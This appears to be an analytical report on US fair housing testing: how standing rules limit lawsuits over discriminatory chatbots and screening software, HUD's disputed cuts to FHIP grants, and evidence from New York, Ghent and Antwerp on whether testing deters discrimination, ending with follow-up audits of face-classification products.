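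The Court called *Havens* "an unusual case" and read it narrowly, but did not overrule it. It reasoned that HOME ran a counselling service as well as campaigning, and that the false answers interfered with its "core business activities", much as a manufacturer injures a shop by selling it defective goods. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, had urged the Court to cut back this kind of standing and reported that it had done so.

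The Supreme Court described the lies as false information that Havens gave to HOME's own employees, and according to the syllabus of the 1982 decision, HOME employed them as testers. This explanation doesn't make clear how lying to someone whose job is to catch lies interferes with counselling. Perhaps a lie to a tester is enough if the group also runs a counselling service. Or perhaps the group must show that the landlord's conduct made it harder to help real clients, which is the safer assumption.

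The Court also rejected what it called the "if not us, who?" argument, saying that it is no basis for standing even if nobody else can sue. Fair housing groups might want to make this argument, because private groups handle most American housing complaints and many violations may go unpunished if those groups cannot sue.

Groups that had won under the old rule now had to prove standing again. *Fair Housing Center of Metropolitan Detroit v. Singh Senior Living*, decided in January 2025, concerned a company that had allegedly refused to accommodate people who needed sign language and given false information about whether it could provide it. The trial judge had found standing because the group spent resources on testing and on counteracting what it found. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Michigan and three other states, said this was no longer enough and that some of its earlier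 decisions had been too lenient. It sent the case back so that the group could gather evidence of interference with its core activities. It gave the group the same opportunity in *Fair Hous. Ctr. of Metro. Detroit v. Am. House Grosse Pointe*.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled against a fair housing group in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026). The centre and Carmen Arroyo, whose son a landlord had rejected, had sued a company whose software reported applicants' criminal records to landlords. The centre said it had diverted resources to investigating the company, assisting applicants and revising its training. The judges saw no difference between this argument and the theory that had failed in 2024. Five months after the hearing, the centre tried to withdraw its claim, but the judges refused to let it.

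The court described the centre's work as advocacy and information, unlike HOME's counselling. This is debatable, because the centre had helped Arroyo with her son's application and with a complaint to the state's human rights commission, which looks fairly close to counselling. But the centre's lawyer had told the judges that its injuries were frustration of its mission and diversion of resources, and that its extra evidence would have shown more of the same injuries. A group that relies on its services to establish standing has to show how the defendant damaged them.

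Arroyo could still sue, although she lost because the judges found that CoreLogic had not caused the rejection. Her claim concerned only the software's effect on Hispanic applicants, so the centre's dismissal ended the claim about its effect on Black applicants, which only the centre had brought.

These limits apply to organizations. In 2025, a federal judge in the Western District of Tennessee declined to extend them to Chapuis, an individual who said that a housing provider had deterred him. The Fifth Circuit also stressed that groups can still help injured people bring their own cases, and that a group with members may be able to sue on behalf of an injured member, though the Louisiana group had no members. Groups may not have this second option for long, because Thomas wrote separately in the 2024 case that he doubts whether the Constitution allows associations to sue for their members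 at all.

### Who could sue over an AI system?

Suppose a landlord's website has a chatbot that answers questions about vacancies. A Black tester gives her own name, asks about two-bedroom apartments, and is told there are none. Ten minutes later, the chatbot offers a White tester three. The Black tester is in much the same position as Coleman because she was given false information about availability, and the wording of section 804(d) does not depend on whether an employee or a program gives it. The White tester is in Willis's position and cannot sue on that ground.

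She would still have to repeat the questions to rule out random variation, and she should save every transcript. She should also conduct the conversation herself, so that there is no doubt that she was the one lied to. In a court that shares Brady's doubts, it would help if she could truthfully explain how the treatment affected her.

The testers who make the best plaintiffs may not make the best experiment. A clean comparison needs names that clearly indicate race, and a Black tester's own name may not. Having a White tester use a typically Black name may improve the experiment but weaken the lawsuit. Section 804(d) forbids lying to "any person because of race" and does not specify whose race, so the White tester could argue that it covers him. But Coleman sued over discrimination on account of her own race, and a judge might well say that nobody denied the White tester equal treatment.

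Testers have a harder time suing over other AI systems. A hotel's chatbot might hide accessible rooms from disabled customers, but Thomas reads the disability law as giving a tester no right to that information. The 2000 ruling on job testers helps with hiring software in three states, though it predates *TransUnion*. For each law an auditor hopes to use, the auditor has to work out what right the tester has personally lost.

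Even in housing, testers have trouble bringing disparate impact claims. If screening software rejects everyone with a criminal record, a tester who asks about the policy may get an accurate answer, in which case nobody has lied to her or treated her differently because of race. The person with standing is an applicant whom the software's user turned away, such as Arroyo's son. An auditor who wants to challenge the software's effect on several groups may need a rejected applicant from each one.

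#### Applicants who do not exist

An auditor can also have a script submit a thousand rental applications in invented names. A federal court would probably dismiss a suit that rested only on these fictitious applicants. The auditor might argue that he received the answers himself, but the software did not turn down any real person because of race. Similarly, some of the credit files in *TransUnion* contained false alerts but never left the company, and the Court saw no concrete harm in a false alert that nobody else had read.

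A real applicant whom the system rejected could still use the thousand tests to help show that race was the reason, because the plaintiff needs standing but each piece of evidence does not. The auditor would then be a witness instead of a plaintiff. This is probably the most natural use of large automated audits in federal court, but it depends on finding a real applicant, and people often do not know that software has treated them unequally.

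#### Groups that run the queries

Suppose a nonprofit spends $200,000 on staff and computing to test leasing chatbots every week, finds discrimination and publishes a report. It has spent the money on gathering information and campaigning against the chatbots' users, as the medical associations did in 2024. It also fails Ho's test, because it would have lost nothing if it had never run a query. Testing more often would increase its spending without changing either result.

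Frequent testing may even count against a tester. Laufer kept a record of the hotels she had sued and the dates by which they had promised to fix their websites, and she went back to check. Justice Thomas of the Supreme Court treated this as a sign that she was doing a public official's job, though a continuous auditor would sensibly do the same.

A housing counselling agency would be in a better position. Its counsellors might use the same chatbots to find apartments for clients, and the chatbots might hide vacancies when a client has a typically Black name. If the agency's records showed that placing a Black client takes nine hours and placing a similar White client takes six, it could argue that discrimination has slowed its ordinary work and that it now helps fewer people. The Fifth Circuit accepted a comparable injury in an earlier case, in which a Texas election law forced a voter outreach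 group to spend longer on each conversation. The agency could use the audit as evidence that the chatbots discriminate.

An auditing group without such a service could work with an agency that has one. Setting up a token service in order to sue would be riskier, because judges watch for groups that manufacture their own standing.

A group that only tests may have one more way to get into court. The medical associations had not claimed an informational injury, which is the denial of information the law entitled them to, and the Sixth Circuit told the trial judge in *Singh* to consider one. The Fair Housing Act defines a "person" to include associations and corporations, so a group could argue that a chatbot violates the group's own right under section 804(d) when it lies to the group's staff. The argument has some appeal, but the group would have to explain how a lie about an apartment can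 be "because of race" when an organization has no race.

Even a tester with a good claim may not get the remedy an AI auditor wants, which is a court order to change the chatbot. The Supreme Court held that Coleman's injury entitled her to seek damages for a past lie. A court order is meant to prevent future harm, so the tester must show that the chatbot is likely to harm her again. She could say that she plans to test it every month, but the landlord would reply that she is choosing to be lied to. A renter who is still looking for a home would have a much better case for the order.

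## Who pays for testing, and what happens when the funder turns against it?

A fair housing group has to pay its testers and investigators whether or not a test leads to a lawsuit. Most groups get that money mainly from the Fair Housing Initiatives Program (FHIP), a HUD grant programme with a budget of $56 million a year. Since February 2025, HUD has cancelled some of the grants, delayed others and tried to redirect a whole year's money to new recipients. Courts and Congress have mostly sided with the groups, but some groups had laid off staff before the money arrived.

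### How the grants work

In the 1970s and 1980s, private groups did much of the enforcement of the Fair Housing Act with very little money. Congress approved a $3 million pilot of FHIP in 1987, with the Reagan administration's support, and extended it in 1990. In 1992 it wrote the programme into the Act, calling support for private enforcement groups "a necessary component of the fair housing enforcement system". This history comes from Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against HUD and gives the groups' side.

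FHIP has three main kinds of grant. The shares in the table are averages over the programme's history, and the award sizes are the averages HUD was planning in early 2026.

| Grant | What it pays for | Usual length | Share of FHIP money | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement (Private Enforcement Initiative) | Complaints, investigations, testing, lawsuits | Three years | 62% | $416,000 |
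| Education (Education and Outreach Initiative) | Teaching the public and landlords about the law | 12 or 18 months | 24% | $143,000 |
| Capacity (Fair Housing Organizations Initiative) | Starting new groups and strengthening existing ones | 12 or 18 months | 11% | $339,000 |

Testing depends mostly on the enforcement grants. Only groups that have been doing enforcement work for at least a year can apply for one. A single grant covers complaints, investigations, testing and litigation, so you can't work out the cost of one test from the size of the grant.

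HUD's regulations also restrict who can test with FHIP money. Testers need training or experience, and they cannot have a financial interest in the result or be related to anyone in the case. The regulations long excluded people with a felony conviction, or any conviction for fraud or perjury, because a landlord's lawyer could use a criminal record to attack a tester's credibility. In 2023 HUD proposed dropping that exclusion.

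Each year HUD publishes notices stating how much money is available, who can apply and how it will score applications. A three-year enforcement grant is less secure than it sounds, because HUD has to sign a new agreement for each year and normally pays for it from that year's appropriation. In practice, the money was steady for decades. *Memorandum of Decision* (Joun, 2026), a ruling in the same lawsuit, quotes a National Fair Housing Alliance official who said that groups "virtually always" received a new enforcement grant when the old one ended, if they had performed well. In the 2024 funding round, HUD made more than 100 awards to 85 organizations.

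This steady funding let groups hire permanent staff, but it also made them dependent on it. In early 2025 the Fair Housing Council of South Texas got about 85% of its $500,000 budget from one enforcement grant. The Intermountain Fair Housing Council, the only organization in Idaho that investigates housing discrimination for the people who face it, got about 90% of its budget from HUD. The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center was less dependent, getting about half of its $800,000 budget from its enforcement grant.

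### Is the money well spent?

HUD commissioned a study of the programme in 2011, which Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance quote at length. It found that grantees saved government investigators work by turning away complaints that the law did not cover or that investigation did not support. It also found that a case was much more likely to end in a settlement or a finding that discrimination had probably occurred when a grantee joined the complaint or represented the person making it. The study called testing evidence particularly valuable and found it almost exclusively in cases that involved a grantee.

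The higher success rate doesn't prove that the grantees' evidence made the difference, because a group that drops its weak complaints passes on cases that might have done better than average anyway. Screening complaints is still useful, though, and it doesn't affect the finding about testing. If almost nobody else supplies test evidence, HUD would lose most of it without the grantees' testing.

In a 1997 review, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office linked the large share of money for enforcement grants to the programme's emphasis on private enforcement. The groups cite the review as further support for their model.

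*Fair Housing Activities*, HUD's budget request for 2026, credits state and local agencies with about 75% of complaints under the Fair Housing Act, whereas the National Fair Housing Alliance's figure of 74% was for private groups. The two counts probably differ because HUD includes only complaints that reach a government body, while the Alliance also includes people who go only to a private group. Without the private groups, state and local agencies handled about 81% of the remaining complaints in the Alliance's figures, which is close to HUD's number.

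The lawsuit overstates the groups' workload in one place, crediting them with more than 32,000 complaints in 2024. That was roughly the total for the groups and government bodies combined. The groups' 74% share was about 24,000, still several times what any government body handled.

### Other ways to pay for tests

Testing can bring in money through the courts. The Fair Housing Act allows a judge to make a losing landlord pay the winner's legal fees, and a group that has standing can also claim damages for harm to its own work. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision on organizational standing has made those damages harder to get, so groups are less likely to be able to replace lost grants with them. A group can still represent an injured renter and recover its lawyers' fees if she wins.

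Lawsuits are also a poor source of funding for routine testing. The money can arrive years after the tests, and a test that finds equal treatment brings in none. A group that depended on this income would have a reason to test landlords who seemed likely to discriminate and could afford to pay, which would make its results harder to generalize to the rest of the market.

States and counties, including California and Fairfax County, have paid for particular rounds of tests. Some state and local enforcement also relies on money from HUD. The department's 2026 budget request included $26 million for 74 state and local agencies, which use it for investigations, staff and training. This funding can also be at risk. Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes* describes a lawsuit in which 16 states and the District of Columbia accused HUD of trying to cut off money for enforcement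 against discrimination based on characteristics such as sexual orientation. The states later agreed to drop the case.

The federal government can also do the testing itself. The Justice Department's Fair Housing Testing Program has an advantage over private groups because the department can sue over a pattern of discrimination without showing that the landlord injured a tester. In 2024, the department accused the developer Toll Brothers of building homes without the accessible features the Act requires. According to the Department of Justice's *Recent Accomplishments Of The Housing And Civil Enforcement Section* (2025), the case began with a complaint to HUD but also relied on evidence from the testing programme. An architecture firm and a construction company paid civil penalties of $30,000 and $10,000, and in March 2025 the department was still reaching settlements over alterations to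 individual buildings.

Such cases can change how a large developer builds, but they are few. The Justice Department handled about 45 fair housing complaints in 2024, or 0.14% of the total. HUD probably couldn't take over the private groups' work either, because its fair housing office has reportedly lost two-thirds of its staff since January 2025.

Government testing programs are as vulnerable to political pressure as private ones. In late 1997 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, announced a small pilot to pay two private groups to run paired tests of employers. Republican leaders in the House of Representatives objected to the use of testers and agreed to increase the commission's budget only if it dropped the plan. The commission abandoned the testing and received the increase.

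### Cancelled grants and unspent money

In February 2025 HUD cancelled 78 active FHIP grants. Four groups sued in Massachusetts, and on 26 March a judge temporarily blocked the cancellations. He lifted his order nineteen days later, as the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, recounts in *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. Dep't of Housing and Urban Development* (2025). The Supreme Court had just ruled on a similar dispute over education grants, and the judge took that ruling to mean that he probably had no power over the case, because disputes over cancelled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government.

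That distinction matters to a small group, which needs the grant to resume before its staff leave. Compensation years later may come too late. In November 2025 the appeals court sent the case back so that both sides could argue about a newer Supreme Court order, without saying whether HUD had acted lawfully. In their 2026 complaint, the groups say a court blocked the cancellations, but their summary leaves out that the judge soon lifted the block.

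The second dispute was over new grants that HUD had still not awarded by the summer of 2025 from its 2024 appropriation, which would expire on 30 September. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington. The law was much clearer here, because the Fair Housing Act says that HUD "shall" use FHIP money for these grants. On 11 August, *Order* (Sooknanan, 2025) required the department to make the funds available before they expired and to report on its progress every week. HUD issued awards on 30 September, but by mid-July 2026 it had still not completed the paperwork for all of them.

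Such a delay can leave a group with fewer staff even when the groups win in court, as happened at the Southwest Fair Housing Council in Arizona. Its three-year grant ran out in June 2025, and there was no new one to apply for. *Trump's War on Fair Housing* (Covert, 2026) reports that the director laid off four of his eight staff, and that those who stayed answered callers more slowly and gave them less help. The group secured new grants in April 2026 and hired three people, only one of whom had worked there before. In late August it was still not back to its old level.

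Meanwhile the administration asked Congress to end FHIP. HUD's 2026 budget request included no money for it and kept only the funding for state and local agencies. Congress refused, and in February 2026 it provided $56 million for FHIP for that year, with minimum amounts for each kind of grant, including $40.5 million for enforcement.

HUD still had the 2025 money to award, and Congress had been less specific about how to spend it. A stopgap law kept spending at the 2024 level without dividing the $56 million among the three grants.

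### Five awards instead of a hundred

On 2 July 2026 HUD published its plans for both years' money. It proposed to put $46 million of the 2025 funds into about five capacity grants, the largest worth $25 million. Universities with law schools would get extra points when applying for that grant. The other $10 million would go to state and local agencies, which had not received FHIP money since 1995. For the first time in the programme's history, a year's funds would include no new enforcement or education grants.

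The size of the awards excluded nearly all the existing groups, so HUD did not have to ban them. The Fair Housing Act limits a capacity grant to half of a recipient's operating budget in any year. The smallest award was about $5 million over two years, or $2.5 million a year, so a recipient would need an annual budget of at least $5 million. Most fair housing groups have budgets between $400,000 and $2 million. HUD also barred recipients from holding two FHIP awards at once, and at least 57 enforcement grants would still be running when the new awards began.

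The work would also change. HUD's suggested uses for the $25 million award included courses for law students, legal clinics and support for small landlords. It named two areas of special focus, religious liberty and discrimination by state and local governments. Religion accounts for about 1% of fair housing complaints. Applicants also had to explain how their project would advance the administration's priorities, such as those on immigration and what it calls "gender ideology".

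HUD's plans for the 2026 money did include enforcement grants, as Congress had required. About $13.6 million would pay for roughly thirteen new grants, and the rest of the $40.5 million would renew existing ones. But groups that had won enforcement grants in 2023 or 2024 could not apply for the new grants, and work under the new grants would not start until July 2027. Many of the 2023 grants will have ended by then, so some of the country's most experienced testers could go until the summer of 2028 without a new enforcement grant.

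#### HUD's case for the change

HUD called this modernization. It argued that its competitions had become formulaic and had sometimes strayed from the programme's purpose. It wanted a wider range of applicants and said the programme needed to deal with a backlog of investigations, less visible discrimination and new technology in the housing market. It expected little harm to existing groups, since most had a year or two left on their grants.

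Some of this is reasonable. The groups' own complaint describes HUD as treating enforcement grants much like an entitlement, and a funder may well want more competition. HUD had already given favoured applicants extra points in 2022, for work on climate change and environmental justice, which a later administration could fairly regard as its predecessor's politics.

HUD argued that Congress had left these choices to it. It relied on *Lincoln v. Vigil*, a 1993 case in which the Indian Health Service had closed a treatment programme for disabled Native American children and moved the money elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that courts could not review that decision, because Congress had provided a lump sum and had not specified by law how to divide it. HUD argued that the 2025 stopgap funding was also a lump sum.

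But the plan did not fit HUD's stated aims very well, since replacing more than a hundred awards with five makes it hard to widen participation. And a group that has lost its next year of funding does not, in practice, have a year or two left.

#### The ruling of August 2026

The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and the National Fair Housing Alliance sued, and on 26 August Judge Myong Joun blocked the plan for the 2025 money. He rejected the comparison with a programme the Indian Health Service had closed, because no law had mentioned that programme, whereas the Fair Housing Act names all three kinds of grant. The groups conceded that the Act does not say how much each kind must get, but Joun held that he could still judge a plan that excluded the organizations Congress had meant to fund.

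Joun then found that HUD had probably broken the rule that a federal agency must give sensible reasons for its decisions. He looked mainly at a memo from the day of the announcement and refused to rely on a fuller explanation that an official gave under oath in August, after the groups sued. The memo contained no explanation of how spending nothing on enforcement grants would modernize them. HUD had also not properly considered the groups that had hired staff expecting further funding. The Alliance had set up one of them, a fair housing council in Memphis, because HUD's 2022 funding notice required it to create a new group. That council was now discussing closure. Joun concluded that HUD's stated reasons were a pretext.

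The judge ordered HUD to distribute the 2025 money the same way as the 2024 money, which left it five weeks before the funds expired. Raymond (2026), in *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*, reports that HUD did not respond to a request for comment, though within days it indicated that it might appeal.

The groups clearly won, but the ruling was narrow. Joun issued a temporary order based on which side was likely to succeed and did not decide whether the Fair Housing Act requires HUD to fund enforcement grants every year. HUD could therefore try a similar plan with better reasons, although the finding of pretext would make judges suspicious. The groups had asked for emergency relief only against the 2025 plan, so the order left the 2026 notices in place, including the ban on recent recipients. Applications under those notices were due on 2 November.

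A higher court might also see HUD's discretion differently. In September an appeals court allowed the department to go ahead with its overhaul of a $4 billion homelessness programme (Raymond, 2026, *Trump administration can proceed with homelessness program overhaul, US court rules*). Homelessness grants come under different laws, so that decision does not settle the fair housing case. But it shows that a funding plan can go ahead even after groups sue to stop it.

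### What protected the money, and what didn't

The groups' success depended largely on how precisely Congress had written the law. Their case was easiest when HUD left money unspent, because the Act requires HUD to use it. When HUD spent the money on other recipients, the groups could point to the grants named in the Act, but the Act sets no fixed share for them. They had the most trouble over the cancelled grants. Their signed agreements gave them less immediate protection than the statute did, because the Supreme Court's ruling raised doubts about whether they had sued in the right court.

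Yearly appropriations let Congress overrule the administration's request to end FHIP, but they also created deadlines that HUD could wait out. If a dispute lasts past 30 September, the money may be gone, which is why both the 2025 and 2026 lawsuits became emergencies. The groups must also persuade Congress to fund FHIP every year. Blackwell (2026), in *National Fair Housing Alliance Files Lawsuit to Preserve Fair Housing Funding*, counts a presidential budget request to eliminate FHIP among the continuing threats to fair housing enforcement. In late November Congress had still not settled HUD's funding for 2027 and faced an 11 December deadline, according to Johnson (2026), in *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess*.

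The minimum amounts in the 2026 appropriation stopped HUD from moving all the enforcement money into capacity grants, but they did not control who received it. HUD could meet the $40.5 million minimum and still exclude recent grantees from new awards, because it writes the annual notices. It can also use the notices to tilt the scoring, which is less obvious. The July notices gave up to four extra points to preferred or first-time applicants and allowed HUD to deduct five for "risk", based partly on news reports, and these adjustments could easily decide a close competition.

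HUD has also announced a rule that could affect testing more directly. It would change which groups qualify for FHIP and define what testing enforcement grants can pay for. HUD plans to issue it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. A narrow definition could, for instance, limit groups to testing landlords who already face a complaint. Groups would then keep their grants but could no longer use them for tests that find discrimination nobody has noticed.

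Relying on one funder would be dangerous even if the law were better worded. A group that gets 85% of its income from a single grant may have to lay off staff within weeks of losing it, and even an emergency lawsuit can take longer. The Massachusetts centre, with half its budget from other sources, expected to lose about half its staff and stop taking new clients. It would probably still have enough people to resume testing if the money came back.

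## Does testing deter discrimination?

A fair housing group that loses its grant stops catching landlords who discriminate. It may also stop deterring them, which could matter more because even a well-funded group can test only a small share of the landlords in its area. There is some evidence that estate agents discriminate less after a personal warning that tests are coming, although the effect seems to fade within several years. The evidence for private landlords is much weaker, and tests that landlords never hear about probably deter very few of them.

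### The expected cost of discriminating

A simple model treats deterrence as a matter of cost. A landlord who discriminates risks a penalty, but only if someone tests him and the test detects what he did:

expected cost = chance of a test × chance that the test detects discrimination × penalty

Suppose testers reach 1% of landlords each year, a test detects discrimination half the time, and the penalty is $50,000, roughly what the Black couple in La Crosse received. The expected penalty for a landlord who discriminates is 0.01 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $250 a year. A landlord who thinks a White tenant will leave if a Black family moves in next door might fear losing a month's rent, say $1,500, so on these numbers he saves money by discriminating.

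A larger penalty doesn't necessarily change that. *The Evolving Challenges of Fair Housing Since 1968* mentions settlements of up to $175,000 in the early years of the Justice Department's testing programme. A settlement of $175,000 would raise the expected cost to only $875.

Reaching even 1% of landlords takes a lot of testing. In the New York City experiment reported in *Can the Government Deter Discrimination?*, Fang, Guess and Humphreys (2019) had testers pursue 2,711 rental advertisements over 20 months. They estimated that a landlord or broker had between a 3.2% and a 15% chance of being in that sample. At that rate, a group would have to pursue very roughly 180 to 850 advertisements a year to reach 1% of the city's landlords and brokers.

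But landlords rarely know the real chance of being tested, so they act on their own estimate. If news of a lawsuit leads a landlord to think that testers visit one landlord in ten, the cost he expects rises from $250 to $2,500, even if the number of tests stays the same. A landlord who has never heard of testing expects no cost at all.

Fang and colleagues use a similar model, in which a landlord discriminates if the benefit to him exceeds the punishment he expects. They add that a warning can reduce the benefit, because it reminds him of a rule he may feel he ought to follow. A fall in discrimination after a warning therefore doesn't prove that the landlord feared a penalty.

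### Did enforcement cause the American decline?

HUD's national studies found that agents became much less likely to deny Black renters an advertised home. The federal government began paying for much more private testing in the 1990s, so enforcement may have contributed, but racial attitudes and the housing market were changing too. Testimony published by PRRAC, a civil rights policy group, warns against crediting the Fair Housing Act for changes that may have resulted from broader shifts in society.

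Agents may also have changed their methods. The same testimony cites evidence that they steered Black home seekers more often in 2000 than in 1989, and suggests that they had learned to use steering in place of mistreatment that is easy to measure. Oh and Yinger also find that steering increased while some other practices declined.

Recent Dutch results raise a similar doubt. National tests in 2024 and 2025 found no statistically significant discrimination by ethnicity, sexual orientation or gender in who got to view a rental home, according to a government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). Yet a large share of letting agents agreed to discriminate when asked.

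Comparing cities gives somewhat better evidence than a national trend. Ross and Galster (2005), in *Fair Housing Enforcement and Changes in Discrimination between 1989 and 2000*, used paired tests from HUD's studies in those two years to compare metropolitan areas. Discrimination against Black renters and buyers fell further where HUD-funded private groups and public agencies did more enforcement, and the link was especially clear for the amount of money courts awarded. That fits the model, in which penalties matter as well as tests. Ross and Galster found no such pattern for Hispanic home seekers, for whom there was much less enforcement.

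The comparison could cover at most 23 metropolitan areas, the number in HUD's 2000 study, so one or two unusual cities might have strongly influenced the result. Enforcement was also not randomly assigned across cities. Cities with severe discrimination in 1989 may have attracted the most lawsuits, and they also had the most room to improve. Ross and Galster call their study exploratory, which seems right.

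### A phone call two hours before the viewing

The New York experiment avoids this problem because it selected at random which landlords got a warning. It ran from April 2012 to December 2013 in partnership with the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the local discrimination law. Three testers of the same sex, one White, one Black and one Hispanic, phoned about each apartment. The experiment included the 653 landlords and brokers who gave all three testers appointments.

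A city employee phoned some landlords about two hours before the first viewing, while a control group received no call. The employee reminded all the landlords he or she phoned of their obligations under fair housing law, and warned some of them that they could face civil penalties of up to $250,000. The testers didn't know which landlords had received a call. After the viewings, they recorded whether the landlord called them back and whether he offered them the apartment.

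The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often minority testers got each response than White testers and how the calls changed that gap.

| Testers and outcome | Gap with no call | Change after reminder | Change after penalty warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, callback | 6.4 | −3.7 (p = 0.41) | −6.6 (p = 0.056) |
| Hispanic, offer | 4.9 | −1.9 (p = 0.59) | −2.3 (p = 0.52) |
| Black, callback | 4.6 | −0.6 (p = 0.90) | +2.0 (p = 0.68) |
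| Black, offer | 2.0 | −0.4 (p = 0.90) | +1.8 (p = 0.62) |

The only promising result is the 6.6-point change for Hispanic callbacks, which would eliminate the gap. Fang and colleagues estimate a probability of about 94% that the penalty warning reduced discrimination on this measure. But this was the best of eight results, and none of the effects was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Based on their description of the method, the p-value of 0.056 also appears to come from a test for a reduction only. Testing for a change in either direction would about double it.

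The experiment was too small to reliably detect effects of around six points, so the results for Black testers don't show that warnings fail. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the threat of a penalty added anything to the reminder. They measured the landlords' behaviour soon after a single call, so the experiment can't show how long an effect might last.

The calls also didn't mention testers. Still, a personal call from an agency known to enforce the law is a much stronger warning than most landlords get. If such a call has an uncertain effect, a landlord who vaguely knows that some group runs tests is unlikely to change much.

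Two other findings help explain why deterrence is difficult. Testers' ratings of how landlords had treated them showed no discrimination against Hispanic testers, but the callbacks and offers did, so landlords have little to fear from applicants' complaints. The three groups of testers were also almost equally successful in booking viewings, so a study that measured only invitations would have missed the later gaps.

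### The letter to every estate agent in Ghent

The Belgian city of Ghent commissioned Van der Bracht, Verhaeghe and Van de Putte to email landlords and agents in the names of matched applicants. The first round covered 1,753 rental homes (*Gelijke toegang tot huisvesting voor elke Gentenaar*, 2015). The results were in the national news in March 2015, and every estate agent then got a letter warning of more tests in the coming weeks and months. Two weeks after the letter, the researchers began a second round, which covered 1,666 homes.

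After the announcement, agents' net discrimination against applicants with foreign names fell from 26% to 10%, far more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). Among private landlords, whom the city could not write to because it had no register of them, it fell from 47% to 43%, which could easily be chance. The announcement had no detectable effect on how agents treated applicants living on benefits.

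Researchers have repeated the tests several times since. Verhaeghe, Dinçer and Luis Vieira (2023), in *Sensibiliserende en juridische praktijktesten op de Gentse woningmarkt*, compare the results for men with Turkish names and men with Belgian names:

| Period | Agents invited Belgian men | Agents invited Turkish men | Net rate, agents | Net rate, private landlords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2015 | 51% | 36% | 26% | 47% |
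| April–June 2015, after the letter | 41% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| November 2016–November 2017 | 41% | 34% | 14% | not tested |
| February 2019 | 40% | 34% | 14% | 21% |
| June 2022–March 2023 | 29% | 23% | 19% | 46% |

These net rates look high compared with American ones because the Belgian formula excludes homes for which neither applicant got an invitation. In the last round, a difference of six percentage points in invitation rates produced a net rate of 19%.

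Agents invited Turkish men exactly as often after the letter as before it. The gap narrowed because they invited fewer Belgian men, which the net rates don't show. Some agents may have stopped giving Belgian applicants special treatment, or the rental market may have been busier in spring, so that agents answered fewer people. The study can't rule out the seasonal explanation because it had no control group of agents who hadn't heard about the tests. Verhaeghe and colleagues think other causes are unlikely because the fall was so large and so quick, but a seasonal change would be quick too.

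If the letter did cause the fall, the simple model doesn't explain why. The letter threatened no penalty and promised not to publish individual agents' results, so officially agents had nothing to lose by failing a test. They may have suspected that penalties would follow, or they may have behaved better because they felt watched. Either way, the effect might not last through years of tests without consequences, as Van der Bracht and colleagues pointed out at the time.

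#### Testing the same agents again

Ghent did introduce consequences. In 2016 and 2017 it had all 86 agents then active in the city tested, some of them ten times, and found a significant pattern of discrimination at 12. Eleven accepted an invitation to talk with Unia, Belgium's equality body, and the city offered training. When testers returned in 2018, none of the 12 still showed a significant pattern. Two remained under suspicion, and Unia filed complaints against them with the profession's disciplinary body. Some of the improvement was probably luck, because when the 12 agents with the worst results are picked from a few tests each, some will look better on a retest even if they haven't changed.

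An earlier simulation suggested that judging one agent reliably takes at least about ten pairs of emails, and more if the agent often ignores both applicants. The 50% chance of detection in the example above would therefore be too high for a single email test of an agent who discriminates only occasionally.

The city planned to repeat its tests every three to four years to get a "speed camera" effect, according to Innovation in Politics' *Tackling Discrimination on the Rental Housing Market*. That may be too infrequent, since agents' net discrimination rate rose from 14% to 19% between the 2019 and 2022–23 rounds. Private landlords' rate had fallen to 21% in 2019 but then returned to 46%. Researchers first took the fall as a sign that the policy was influencing landlords too, but the 21% figure came from a single month and may have been a fluke.

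Agents who were tested in 2016–17 had a net discrimination rate of 12% in the latest round, compared with 20% for the rest. This suggests that the policy still had some effect and that newcomers caused part of the rise. But the city did not choose the previously tested agents at random. They had worked in Ghent for years, and agents based in the city discriminated less than those from elsewhere (11% against 24%), so local experience might explain some of the difference.

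Verhaeghe and colleagues also flagged 17 of the 209 agents in that round for at least occasional discrimination, and eight of those had been through the earlier tests. They conclude that information and persuasion can do no more with this group. But the threshold was loose. Two invitations sent only to the control applicant could be enough to flag an agent if none went only to the other applicant, so some of the 17 may have been flagged by chance.

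*Opvolgmeting Antwerpen huurwoningenmarkt 2024* (2024) reports that agents' net discrimination rate in Antwerp fell from 17% to 10% between a baseline study and a follow-up. The rate fell among both agents who had discriminated consistently and those who had done so occasionally. This makes it less likely that Ghent's result was a fluke, though it is also a before-and-after comparison.

The paired tests in both cities measured only whether applicants were invited to view a home. An agent worried about email tests can invite everyone and still choose the White applicant afterwards, and in New York the gaps appeared after the viewing.

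### Do companies fix AI products after a public audit?

The best-known evidence comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018, an audit called *Gender Shades* reported that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The audit compared error rates across different faces, so it was not a paired test, but it raised the same question about deterrence. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the products to see whether naming the companies had made a difference.

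Microsoft, Megvii and IBM had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Megvii and 17.0% for IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%.

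This suggests that public naming worked, and the companies acted without any legal penalty. But the first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can say whether they improved over the same period. IBM was also not far ahead of Kairos. The products are long out of date, so the study is now most useful as an example of how to check whether an audit had any effect.

Later evidence is broader but less systematic. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists cases in which outside investigations led to voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, and recalls or radical redesigns of the software. It also credits *Gender Shades* with revealing that the US government's own tests of face recognition had for years not measured differences between demographic groups. The list shows that audits can change products, but not how often, because it doesn't count the audits that companies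 ignored.

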